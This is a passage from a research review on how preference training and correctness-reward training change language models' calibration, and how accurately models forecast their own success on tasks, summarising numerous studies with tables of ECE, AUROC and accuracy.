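Their experiment put a ceiling on the margin m, so that a pair stops contributing to training once its margin reaches the ceiling. The ceiling is 3.8 × exp(−h), where h is the starting model's uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1, so it falls from 3.8 when the model is certain to 1.4 when it is completely unsure. They trained an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B on preference pairs for ten passes, with and without the ceiling, and tested both versions on the same 22,267 factual questions as before.

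| Passes over the data | Confident errors, standard DPO | Confident errors, with ceiling | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, with ceiling | ECE, standard | ECE, with ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 47.6% | 47.6% | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 46.8% | 47.5% | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 2,045 | 1,610 | 45.8% | 47.5% | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 43.8% | 47.6% | 0.39 | 0.33 |
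| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 42.9% | 47.6% | 0.41 | 0.36 |

Compared with standard DPO, the ceiling reduced confident errors by 35.3% after eight passes, but by only 2.4% after one pass, when confident errors had barely increased from their level before training (1,615 to 1,630). Part of the difference after eight passes arose because standard DPO made the model wrong more often, which left more errors to be confident about. After eight passes, 19% of wrong answers were confident with standard DPO, compared with 13% with the ceiling.

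Other details suggest that the margin is not the whole explanation. Between the eighth and tenth passes of standard DPO, the gap between the scores of the top two tokens kept growing, yet confident errors fell by 272. With the ceiling, that gap stayed almost constant from the fifth pass, but ECE still rose. Results for other models were mixed. On a Llama model, standard DPO raised confident errors from 102 to 132 and the ceiling brought them down to 94, while on Qwen3-8B margins didn't grow out of control and the ceiling didn't help. The appendix also gives different reductions for some passes, such as 21.9% instead of 14.7% after three passes.

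Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) give better evidence in *Know When You're Wrong* that DPO's objective can harm calibration even without a human preference for confidence. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B on the same seven benchmarks by different methods, and built the DPO pairs from correct and incorrect answers instead of human judgments. Supervised fine-tuning cut the average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034, while DPO made the model's confidence less reliable. However, the comparison favors supervised fine-tuning because the training data included questions about whether the model's own answers were right, which gave it direct practice at what they measured.

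### Raters and reward models mark down doubt

If raters prefer confident language, reward models will learn that preference and training will pass it on to the language model. Concentration can occur even without this preference.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined public preference datasets, including some from OpenAI and Anthropic. They counted expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, maybe", and of emphatic certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain". Doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Emphatic certainty was also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). So the raters slightly penalised doubt, didn't reward emphasis, and liked plain statements best.

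Plain statements come across as confident. In a trivia game that Zhou and colleagues ran with 25 people, players relied on an AI's answer nearly 90% of the time when the answer began with a plain phrase, about as often as when it began with an emphatic one. When it began with an expression of doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

These counts don't control for quality. Hedged answers may be wrong more often, in which case raters would be right to reject them. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) came closer to isolating tone by giving models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers' ratings of quality correlated at 0.68 with their ratings of assertiveness. Better answers could simply sound more assertive, but the researchers also checked a sample of the responses for errors themselves. Crowdworkers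 missed more factual errors when the writing was assertive. They also thought the cautious responses contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer.

Reward models are much more biased than the raw preference data. Zhou and colleagues gave an open reward model questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening words of an answer. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86.

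The most detailed study of this bias is *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024). They used RewardBench, a test that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse response. They added a confidence score to each response, chosen at random from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low. An added instruction explained the scale.

The reward models consistently favoured a response with a high score over the same response with a low score, for both better and worse responses. When the better response had the low score and the worse response had the high one, they chose the worse response much more often than they did without scores. The bias varied between reward models and was weaker without the instruction explaining the scale.

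Newer reward models have the same problem. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on RewardBench's successor and the older model that Zhou and colleagues had used. Some answers were given the opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A wrong answer should score higher with this hedge than without it, since the hedge warns the reader, but all five models scored it lower. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

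Fein and colleagues removed much of this bias without retraining. They found the direction in a reward model's internal activations that separates hedged answers from direct ones, and subtracted it. Afterwards, the reward models favoured direct answers on questions where they could identify the right answer and hedged answers where they couldn't. Their average accuracy on the RewardBench successor stayed at 70.1%. But the researchers did not train language models with either the original or the modified reward models, so their results don't show how much of the bias a tuned model picks up.

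### From a biased reward to a confident model

Zhou and colleagues found that the wording of OpenAI's GPT-3 models became more confident after RLHF, as expected. The base model and the version after supervised fine-tuning expressed doubt more often than emphatic certainty, while the RLHF version expressed emphatic certainty more often.

To study stated confidence, Leng and colleagues trained supervised fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B on 20,480 prompts, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. The first version of the training was plain PPO, with no added requests for a confidence score. In the second, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked the model to end with a confidence score from 0 to 10, and the reward model rated the response with the score included. Two further versions used the same prompts as the second but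 corrected the reward.

The first correction, PPO-M, changes the reward model. Leng and colleagues took existing preference pairs and made a high-confidence and a low-confidence copy of each response. They then trained the reward model further to score the high-confidence copy higher if the response was chosen and the low-confidence copy higher if it was rejected. This doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

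The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores. It removes the confidence line, scores the rest of the response, and compares the result with a running average of recent scores. If r is the response's score, a the running average and s the stated confidence rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the model receives

r + 2 × (r − a) × (s − 0.5)

For example, a response that scores 1.5 when the average is 0.5 gets a reward of 2.3 with a confidence of 0.9 but only 0.7 with a confidence of 0.1. For a response that scores −0.5, a confidence of 0.9 lowers the reward to −1.3 and a confidence of 0.1 raises it to 0.3.

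The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B when it answered directly, without writing out its working. Each cell gives the ECE of the model's stated confidence, with accuracy in brackets.

| Test | Before PPO | Plain PPO | PPO with confidence requests | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 0.86 (12%) | 0.88 (11%) | 0.90 (10%) | 0.84 (12%) | 0.80 (10%) |
| Science exams | 0.09 (87%) | 0.07 (91%) | 0.10 (90%) | 0.03 (90%) | 0.03 (91%) |
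| Common sense | 0.21 (72%) | 0.17 (76%) | 0.22 (77%) | 0.12 (77%) | 0.05 (77%) |
| TruthfulQA | 0.46 (41%) | 0.43 (47%) | 0.55 (44%) | 0.40 (47%) | 0.35 (45%) |
| Counting objects | 0.51 (48%) | 0.51 (49%) | 0.50 (50%) | 0.48 (51%) | 0.44 (51%) |
| Professional exams | 0.43 (48%) | 0.41 (50%) | 0.50 (50%) | 0.38 (50%) | 0.33 (48%) |

Leng and colleagues write that plain PPO worsened calibration, but in their results for Llama, expected calibration error (ECE) fell in 9 of 12 cases, counting tests both with and without written-out working. Plain PPO still raised Llama's mean confidence in all 12 cases, if we assume that the model was overconfident at every level of confidence, so that its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On the same assumption, ECE fell only where accuracy rose more than confidence.

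The increase was small, however, at 0.2 to 2.3 percentage points. Mean confidence was already between 86% and 99% before PPO began, which left little room for an increase. Most of the overconfidence in this experiment preceded preference training.

The version with confidence requests provides the strongest evidence that a biased reward can change stated confidence. By the same calculation, its mean confidence on direct answers was between 99% and 100% on all six tests. On school arithmetic, it was right 10% of the time but gave the maximum confidence score almost every time. Its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.52, so its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. It used the same starting model and reward model as plain PPO, and the main difference was that the model had to state a confidence that the reward model could score.

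Both corrections improved calibration on all six tests, with little loss of accuracy. Ratings of the model's general chat ability also stayed close to plain PPO's 8.00 out of 10, at 8.05 for PPO-M and 7.87 for PPO-C. But the corrections mostly lowered confidence on right and wrong answers alike. Average AUROC on the six tests, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.55 for plain PPO, 0.56 for PPO-M and 0.54 for PPO-C. On arithmetic, the model trained with PPO-C still had a mean confidence of about 91% but got only 10% of answers right.

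PPO-C adjusts the reward in proportion to stated confidence, so a model does best by stating maximum confidence when its expected score is above average and zero when it is below. An intermediate value such as 70% is never the best choice. A reward based on the Brier score, by contrast, is highest when the model states its true chance of being right. PPO-C also uses a high reward as a sign of a good answer, so any other mistakes the reward model makes carry over.

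Leng and colleagues had more success when they adapted PPO-M's method to DPO. For a DPO-tuned Mistral-7B answering directly, the correction cut ECE on five of the six tests, for example from 0.29 to 0.10 on TruthfulQA. AUROC rose on all six, from an average of 0.55 to 0.61, so the model's confidence became somewhat better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

A confident tone may also come from training data other than preference data. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a survey of how models express uncertainty in words, also discusses biases in the text used for base training and the examples used for instruction tuning. This fits the high confidence that Leng and colleagues' models showed before PPO.

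### Whether the effect reaches forecasts of success

Like the comparisons of base and tuned models, these training experiments measured confidence in short answers, not an agent's forecast that it will complete a long task. Such a forecast is also output, so concentration could make a model that used to vary between 60%, 70% and 80% settle on one of them. That would make its forecasts more consistent, but not necessarily higher. They would rise only if training rewarded higher numbers, or if the model based its forecast on how strongly it favoured a particular plan. Nobody has shown that models forecast in this second way.

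The more likely cause is that raters penalize doubt. Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets generally lack requests for a confidence score, so raters may see few explicit forecasts. But they see responses to coding questions, and may prefer one that ends "this fixes the bug" to one that ends "this may fix the bug". A model could learn from these comparisons to be generally positive about its own work, and carry that over to forecasts.

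Leng and colleagues' experiment with plain PPO partly tests this, because the model was trained on ordinary responses and had to carry over whatever it learned to a numerical rating. Its stated confidence rose by at most 2.3 points, but when the training rewarded confidence scores directly, they rose almost to the maximum. This suggests that the carry-over is much weaker than the direct effect, although the high starting level may have hidden some of the carry-over. For comparison, Kaddour and colleagues found gaps of up to 55 points between finished agents' predicted and actual success.

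Work on other kinds of self-prediction also gives reason for caution about assuming that what a model learns about itself on one task will carry over to another. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) describes training models to predict one aspect of their own behaviour and then testing them on others. Every version of a Llama model whose training included supervised fine-tuning did worse on average than the untrained model, while every version trained by reinforcement learning alone did better. None of this training used preference data, but it shows that learning on one task may help, hurt or make no difference on another, depending on the training method.

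A direct test would compare a model's forecasts of its own success at tasks just before and just after preference training. There appears to be no published study of this kind. It would be easier to run than a comparison with base models, because both versions can already follow instructions. The copies of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 saved before and after DPO would be suitable.

The researcher would give both copies the same tools and tasks, ask each to estimate its chance of success before it starts, and run every task several times. The researcher would need to report estimates and success rates separately, since preference training could widen the overconfidence gap by making the agent worse at the tasks without changing its estimates.

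To find out why forecasts changed, the researcher could train three versions from the same starting copy. The first would train on ordinary preference data, the second on the same data without the penalty on doubt, and the third on pairs that differ only in something irrelevant, such as formatting. If forecasts rose only with the ordinary data, the penalty on doubt would be the likely cause. If they rose in all three, the cause would more likely be concentration or some other general effect of preference training. Each version could also forecast the others' results on the same tasks, which would show whether it had become optimistic about itself or had just learned to write higher numbers.

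## How rewards for correct answers change confidence

Developers also train current agents with rewards for correct answers, so an agent's optimism may have nothing to do with human preferences. In its basic form, this training gives a response 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it isn't. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that such a reward doesn't penalize confidence in a wrong answer. A model that writes "I'm 95% sure" beside a wrong answer gets the same 0 as one that writes "I'm 20% sure". Confidence can still change during training, even though the reward doesn't depend on it.

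### How confidence can rise without a reward

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. For each question, the model samples a group of responses and a checker scores them. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation. If two of eight responses are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right response gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of right responses more likely and those of wrong responses less likely, including any statement of confidence. If all eight are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

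If a model tends to state higher confidence when it is right, rewarding correct answers also reinforces high confidence, so its confidence rises along with its accuracy. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* for any measure of confidence that correlates with correctness. They conclude that raising an overconfident model's accuracy conflicts with improving its calibration.

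However, their proof assumes that accuracy stays fixed while confidence changes. To let both change, we can assume, as a simplification, that training can adjust the probability of each response separately. For a small training step, mean confidence then rises by the gain in accuracy multiplied by the difference between the model's mean confidence when right and when wrong. If those means are 90% and 80%, a one-point gain in accuracy raises mean confidence by only 0.1 points. Since the difference can't exceed 1, confidence never rises more than accuracy, and the overconfidence gap on the training question never widens. The gap can widen on new questions because the higher confidence may carry over when the gain in accuracy doesn't.

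Concentrating probability on one answer is also less harmful here than in preference training, where the reward may favour a wrong answer. A reliable checker never rewards a wrong answer to a training question, so certainty is justified once the model has learned to answer that question correctly every time. But the model may become equally certain on questions it hasn't mastered. Ma and colleagues also overstate the case when they write that the best possible policy puts all its probability on a single response, since any mixture of correct responses earns the full reward.

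When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an already tuned model, with GRPO on competition mathematics, its mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, the part of the calibration error that comes from overconfidence grew from 0.312 to 0.362. However, it isn't clear what these figures measure, because the paper defines token-based confidence as the product of all the token probabilities in a response, which would be close to zero for a long solution.

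### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

A reward of 1 or 0 also gives a model no reason to abstain. A guess with a 5% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.05, while "I don't know" gets 0. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) prove that under this kind of grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. Their argument mainly concerns benchmarks, the tests developers use to compare models, but it applies equally to training rewards. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, where a model has to repair real software and succeeds only if its patch passes the tests.

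They propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying the expected score for answering by 1 − t gives p − t, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining exactly when p is above t. At a threshold of 0.5, each error loses one point, as in the experiment by Barkan and colleagues where a failure costs a dollar. At 0.9, each error loses nine points. At 0.75, the penalty should be 3, although the paper gives 2, which is the penalty for a threshold of two-thirds. In ordinary grading, t is 0 and errors lose no points.

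Kalai and colleagues want test writers to state the threshold in each question. A model that estimates its own chances accurately can then do as well as possible at every threshold by following one rule, which is to answer whenever its chance of being correct is above the threshold. If the threshold isn't stated, whether a cautious model scores higher than a bold one depends on the penalty for wrong answers.

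An agent working on a repair earns 0 whether it gives up or submits a broken patch, so training favours submitting something. This rewards guessing but not overstating the chance of success, because a model could submit its best patch and honestly add that it has a 5% chance of working without lowering its reward. The argument by Kalai and colleagues is therefore a better explanation of why agents would rarely decline a task than of why their estimates are too high.

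Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers, then tested whether they would abstain on problems that have no answer, for example because a necessary number is missing. The instructions told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. On one set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct replied "I don't know" 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models did so at most 1% of the time after training. Two of the four were base models, and none had abstained often before training, which limited how far their rates could fall.

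Shi and colleagues then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 85% of the unanswerable word problems, while its accuracy on five sets of ordinary problems fell by 0 to 7 points. This suggests that the loss of caution came from which answers were rewarded, not from reinforcement learning itself. However, noticing that a number is missing is easier than judging one's own chance of solving a hard but solvable problem, and "I don't know" still earned nothing on solvable problems.

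### Adding a stage to a tuned model

Xie and colleagues also included GRPO in their comparison of supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They trained three copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data, one with each method. For tasks with fixed options, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label relative to the other labels. For other tasks, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The table shows averages over seven benchmarks.

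| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

GRPO and DPO had similar effects. Neither increased the average calibration error, although according to the abstract both made the model's confidence less reliable. After GRPO, ECE fell by 2.8 percentage points and accuracy rose by 2.4, so better accuracy accounts for most of the improvement. The exception was trivia questions without supporting documents, where ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.191 while accuracy barely changed. DPO did more harm to discrimination. On school arithmetic, for instance, AUROC dropped from 0.773 to 0.629.

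Correctness rewards and supervised fine-tuning affect a model's confidence differently when the training questions are about its own answers, such as "Is this answer correct?". Suppose a model answers a certain kind of problem correctly 60% of the time. Under a correctness reward, always saying "Yes" earns 0.6 on average, while saying "Yes" 60% of the time earns only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, so the reward pushes the model towards certainty. Supervised fine-tuning uses a cross-entropy loss, which is lowest when the model gives "Yes" a probability of 60%.

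Xie and colleagues report that the last training stage of Qwen3-4B-Instruct was already GRPO, so their experiment shows the effect of a second round. The first round may already have made the model's confidence estimates worse. Most of the starting model's confidence values were close to 0 or 1, which made them hard to use. When the model was set to look up documents whenever its confidence fell below a threshold, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a lookup only from 25% to 31%. In the version with supervised fine-tuning, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%.

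Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, found the same contrast in three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 500 commonsense questions or 500 content moderation decisions, and also tested it on an unseen related dataset. They measured confidence as the probability of the token that gave the decision, such as "B" or "Unsafe". The table shows averages over the three models. Yaldiz and colleagues call their starting models "base", but these were the released versions, which had already been tuned.

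| Test | Accuracy: start, SFT, GRPO | ECE: start, SFT, GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense, same dataset | 75%, 76%, 80% | 0.23, 0.07, 0.19 |
| Commonsense, new dataset | 86%, 87%, 91% | 0.12, 0.05, 0.08 |
| Moderation, same dataset | 79%, 86%, 89% | 0.19, 0.04, 0.11 |
| Moderation, new dataset | 80%, 83%, 85% | 0.19, 0.09, 0.15 |

GRPO lowered ECE almost entirely by making the models more accurate. If the models were overconfident at every confidence level, their mean confidence was about 98% or 99% before GRPO and between 98% and 100% after it. In this case, training on correctness rewards preserved existing overconfidence. Confidence started lower in the experiment by Ma and colleagues, so it could rise.

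Yaldiz and colleagues looked for the source of this certainty by sampling 64 responses to each training question from the starting models. In 95% to nearly 100% of the responses, the decision token had a probability above 0.99, whether or not the decision was right. They conclude that reinforcement learning had no calibrated responses to reinforce. A plain correctness reward wouldn't have favoured calibrated responses anyway, but the finding means that even a reward for calibration would have had few to reinforce. The team therefore changed the training loss on the decision token instead.

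A second test showed why the decision token's probability was so high. The researchers replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that had led to a different option. The model switched to that option in 92% to 100% of cases, and again gave it a probability close to 1. So the decision token mostly copies the conclusion of the reasoning above it, and its probability measures how clearly the reasoning points to an option but is weak evidence that the reasoning is sound.

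This also makes the comparison with supervised fine-tuning less fair. The fine-tuned models answered without reasoning because their training examples contained only the right option. Their decision tokens could therefore still reflect uncertainty about the question, while those of the GRPO models came after the reasoning had already determined the answer. Some of the difference in calibration may come from the lack of reasoning rather than from the training method.

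### Confidence before and after reasoning

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, avoided that problem by training every version to reason. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three copies, each trained further on the same pool of mathematics problems. The supervised copy imitated only the correct solutions from a larger teacher model. The reinforcement learning copy used GRPO with a reward for correct answers. The third used on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token.

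They measured confidence by how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities were. The score is the average negative log-probability of the few most likely tokens, which is high when one token has nearly all the probability. Before reasoning begins, the score depends only on the probabilities for the first token of the response, so a model that opens every solution in the same way could score highly on problems it cannot solve.

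The AUROC figures below show how well this score separated problems the model went on to solve from those it didn't. A problem counted as solved if the most common answer among many attempts was right. The last two columns show accuracy when all the attempts vote on the answer and when only the most confident tenth vote. Here the score is an average over the whole response.

| Version | AUROC before reasoning, mean of four tests | AUROC before reasoning, MATH500 | Accuracy, all attempts vote | Accuracy, most confident tenth vote |
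|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 0.613 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 0.580 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Correctness-reward training | 0.320 | 0.255 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 0.734 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

The reinforcement learning model's score had an AUROC of 0.320, well below chance, so it tended to be higher on problems the model would fail. Li and colleagues describe the model as weak at judging difficulty before it reasons, but reversing the ranking would give an AUROC of 0.680, better than any other version. The score therefore carried information about difficulty, though a user would need past results to know to reverse it.

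Once the reasoning was complete, the same reinforcement learning model had the most useful confidence. Counting only its most confident attempts in the vote raised accuracy by 5.4 points, while doing the same for the supervised and distilled models lowered their accuracy by about 5 points each. Li and colleagues found that the reinforcement learning model was at first almost equally confident in right and wrong solutions, and that a gap appeared after it had settled on an approach. The distilled model eventually became more confident in its wrong solutions than in its right ones.

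The averages are uncertain because three of the four test sets are small. Two have 30 problems each and one has 40, yet each counts as much as MATH500, which has 500. The reinforcement learning model solved about 87% of the 40-problem set, so its AUROC of 0.180 there depends on about five unsolved problems. Its largest gain from the confidence filter, from 29.3% to 40.7% on AIME 2025, amounts to three or four problems. The reversed ranking also appears on MATH500, so it is unlikely to be only noise.

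These results can't show that training with correctness rewards makes models more optimistic, because AUROC measures only ranking and the researchers never asked a model for its chance of success. The results do give a reason to test an agent's estimates both before and after its work, since one training method can harm the signal at one point and improve it at the other.

### Starting from a base model

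Xie, Yaldiz, Li and their colleagues all began with models that developers had already tuned, so their experiments show the effect of one more stage of tuning, not the total change from a base model. Developers' reports rarely show that change either. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

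In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) applied correctness-reward training to the base version of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, without a supervised or preference stage first. They trained one copy on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and another on mathematics. They then had each copy state its confidence in its answers, on the kind of questions it had trained on and on other kinds.

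| Training data | Test questions | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, trained | ECE, base | ECE, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 39.7% | 63.0% | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | Six other sets | 53.3% | 53.9% | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Mathematics | Three mathematics sets | 56.1% | 72.9% | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Mathematics | Five other sets | 47.8% | 52.5% | 0.45 | 0.49 |

Calibration improved on the kind of question used in training and worsened on other kinds. We would expect this if confidence rises on all questions but accuracy rises mainly on the kind used in training. A developer who checks calibration only on the training task could therefore think that the training had helped.

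After training on HotpotQA, the model stated near-certainty almost every time. Its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, the same as its error rate, and its AUROC was 0.50. A model that answered "100%" to every request would get exactly these scores. If the base model was overconfident at every level, its mean confidence was already about 93%, so training added about 7 points, although the researchers asked the trained model for a confidence figure only during testing. Plain preference training added at most 2.3 points in the experiment by Leng and colleagues, also from a high starting level.

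A model can therefore become almost uniformly certain of its answers without preference training. Most of the high confidence here came from the base model, not from correctness-reward training. The lack of a reward for accurate confidence still matters, because when Damani and colleagues added one, ECE on HotpotQA fell to 0.03 with nearly the same accuracy.

On HotpotQA, the average probability of the trained model's answer tokens separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.72, while its stated confidence did no better than chance. On mathematics, the same token measure was barely better than chance, at 0.52. Agents usually work through a problem at length before they submit anything, which is closer to the mathematics case, so their token probabilities may not supply the information missing from their stated estimates.

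## Predictions made before the task begins

In their first experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested the simplest kind of advance estimate. They took 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark and asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families how likely they were to solve each one in a single attempt. Separately, they had each model attempt the tasks.

The prompt told the model not to solve the problem yet and encouraged caution by warning that failing at it later would be "a very costly mistake". Every model still predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. Barkan and colleagues didn't run a version without the warning, so the warning's effect on the estimates is unknown.

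They also checked whether more capable models did better, ordering each family by a combined score on tests of coding, science and general knowledge. Overconfidence fell steadily from the weakest Claude model to the strongest, but showed no trend among the Llama and GPT models. Most models ranked the tasks better than chance. More capable Claude models seemed to rank them better, though most Claude models still did worse at this than several Llama and GPT models.

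Ranking BigCodeBench tasks doesn't require much self-knowledge. When the researchers compared results for a later experiment, they found 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that none had. A model could rank many of these correctly just by recognising which tasks are hard for models in general.

The researchers had also switched off hidden reasoning, and the prompt didn't mention this. A model that usually reasons before it answers may have predicted how well it would do with reasoning, then attempted the task without it. That could explain part of the gap for newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT 5.1, but not for the older models that never had hidden reasoning.

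### Many-step tasks at the command line

Suvarna and colleagues tested longer tasks, such as configuring systems and fixing repositories from a command line, using one benchmark of 100 tasks and a harder one of 89. Each model read only the task description and estimated its chance of success five times, and the researchers averaged those estimates. Each model also attempted each task 32 times, so the researchers could compare the average estimate with a success rate instead of a single result.

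The predicted rates below are the success rates plus the gaps that Suvarna and colleagues report.

| Benchmark | Model | Predicted success | Actual success | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 13 points |
| Easier | Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | 22 points |
| Easier | Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | 38 points |
| Harder | GLM-5.2 | 77% | 62% | 15 points |
| Harder | Tmax-9B | 56% | 32% | 24 points |
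| Harder | Qwen3.5-9B | 63% | 22% | 41 points |

On the easier benchmark, the three models predicted similar success rates but achieved very different ones. The weaker models were more overconfident mainly because they failed more often.

The estimates also did little to distinguish easier tasks from harder ones. On the easier benchmark, the Brier scores were 0.21 for GLM-5.2, about 0.30 for Tmax-9B and 0.40 for Qwen3.5-9B. Subtracting each model's average gap from all its estimates would lower these to about 0.19, 0.25 and 0.26. A model that gave its true average success rate for every task would score almost the same (0.20, 0.25 and 0.24). Some individual estimates were sensible, though. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B gave itself an 18% chance and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 gave itself a 96% chance and succeeded 29 times.

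Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with further training for terminal work, so comparing the two shows the effect of that training. On the easier benchmark, success rose by 13 points and predicted success fell by 3. On the harder one, success rose by 10 points and predicted success fell by 7. The training reduced overconfidence, mostly by making the model better at the tasks. Suvarna and colleagues call Qwen3.5-9B the "base" of Tmax-9B because it was the starting point, but it had already been tuned.

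The size of the gap also depends on the harness, the software that passes commands and results between the model and the computer. In a smaller test on the easier benchmark, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded 43% of the time with one harness and 25% with another, and GLM-5.2 ranged from 73% to 84%. GLM-5.2's prediction of 86% would have been nearly right with its best harness, and Qwen3.5-9B's prediction would have been 55 points too high with its worst. The prompt for the estimate mentioned only "a terminal environment", so some of the error comes from conditions the prompt left out.

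Kaddour and colleagues also found overestimates before the work began in their software-repair experiment.

### Newer models and open problems

One of the largest gaps between predicted and actual success comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis, keeping only those it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each and then spent about three weeks working on them. The researchers later removed problems that were badly stated or already solved, which left 87. The model's mean estimate for these was 62%, but it settled only 9 (10%).

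The estimates were better at ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved 6 of the 26 problems it rated at 70% or higher, and 3 of the other 61. A mathematician could use its estimates to choose where to start, but not to judge how likely a solution was.

The average gap is larger because the model chose problems it rated above 50%. If a model's estimates are right on average over all open problems but contain large random errors, the problems it rates above 50% will include many it has overrated and exclude those it has underrated. The 52-point gap therefore shows what happens when a user asks the model to pick problems it can solve, not how far it would overestimate on problems chosen by someone else. Even with this selection, a well-calibrated model would have solved about 62% of the problems it rated at 62%.

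*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for estimates before they answered questions in three subjects.

| Subject | ECE, GPT-5.4 | ECE, Sonnet 4.6 | AUROC, GPT-5.4 | AUROC, Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Logic | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Mathematics | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.50 |

The calibration errors are hard to interpret because Kale, to get enough right and wrong answers, chose questions so that neither group exceeded 65% of the total. Suppose a model gets 95% of school arithmetic questions right and always predicts 95%. It is well calibrated, but discarding right answers until they make up only 65% of those left would raise its ECE to 0.30. Discarding answers at random within each group has little effect on AUROC, so the ranking results are more reliable, though they vary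 a lot by subject. Sonnet 4.6 ranked logic questions best of all but did no better than chance on mathematics.

### How people do on the same tasks

Barkan and colleagues had no human comparison, because paying people to attempt long coding tasks would be expensive. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people with chatbots on cheaper tasks. In one study, participants guessed what 20 sketches showed, as in Pictionary. In another, they answered 22 trivia questions by saying whether the true number was above or below a given figure. Everyone did a short practice round with feedback and then predicted their total score.

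The last column shows the average size of the error, ignoring whether the prediction was too high or too low.

| Task | Participant | Predicted score | Actual score | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sketches | People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 3.0 |
| 20 sketches | ChatGPT-4 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 1.5 |
| 20 sketches | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.9 | 9.1 |
| 22 trivia questions | People | 11.2 | 11.5 | 3.5 |
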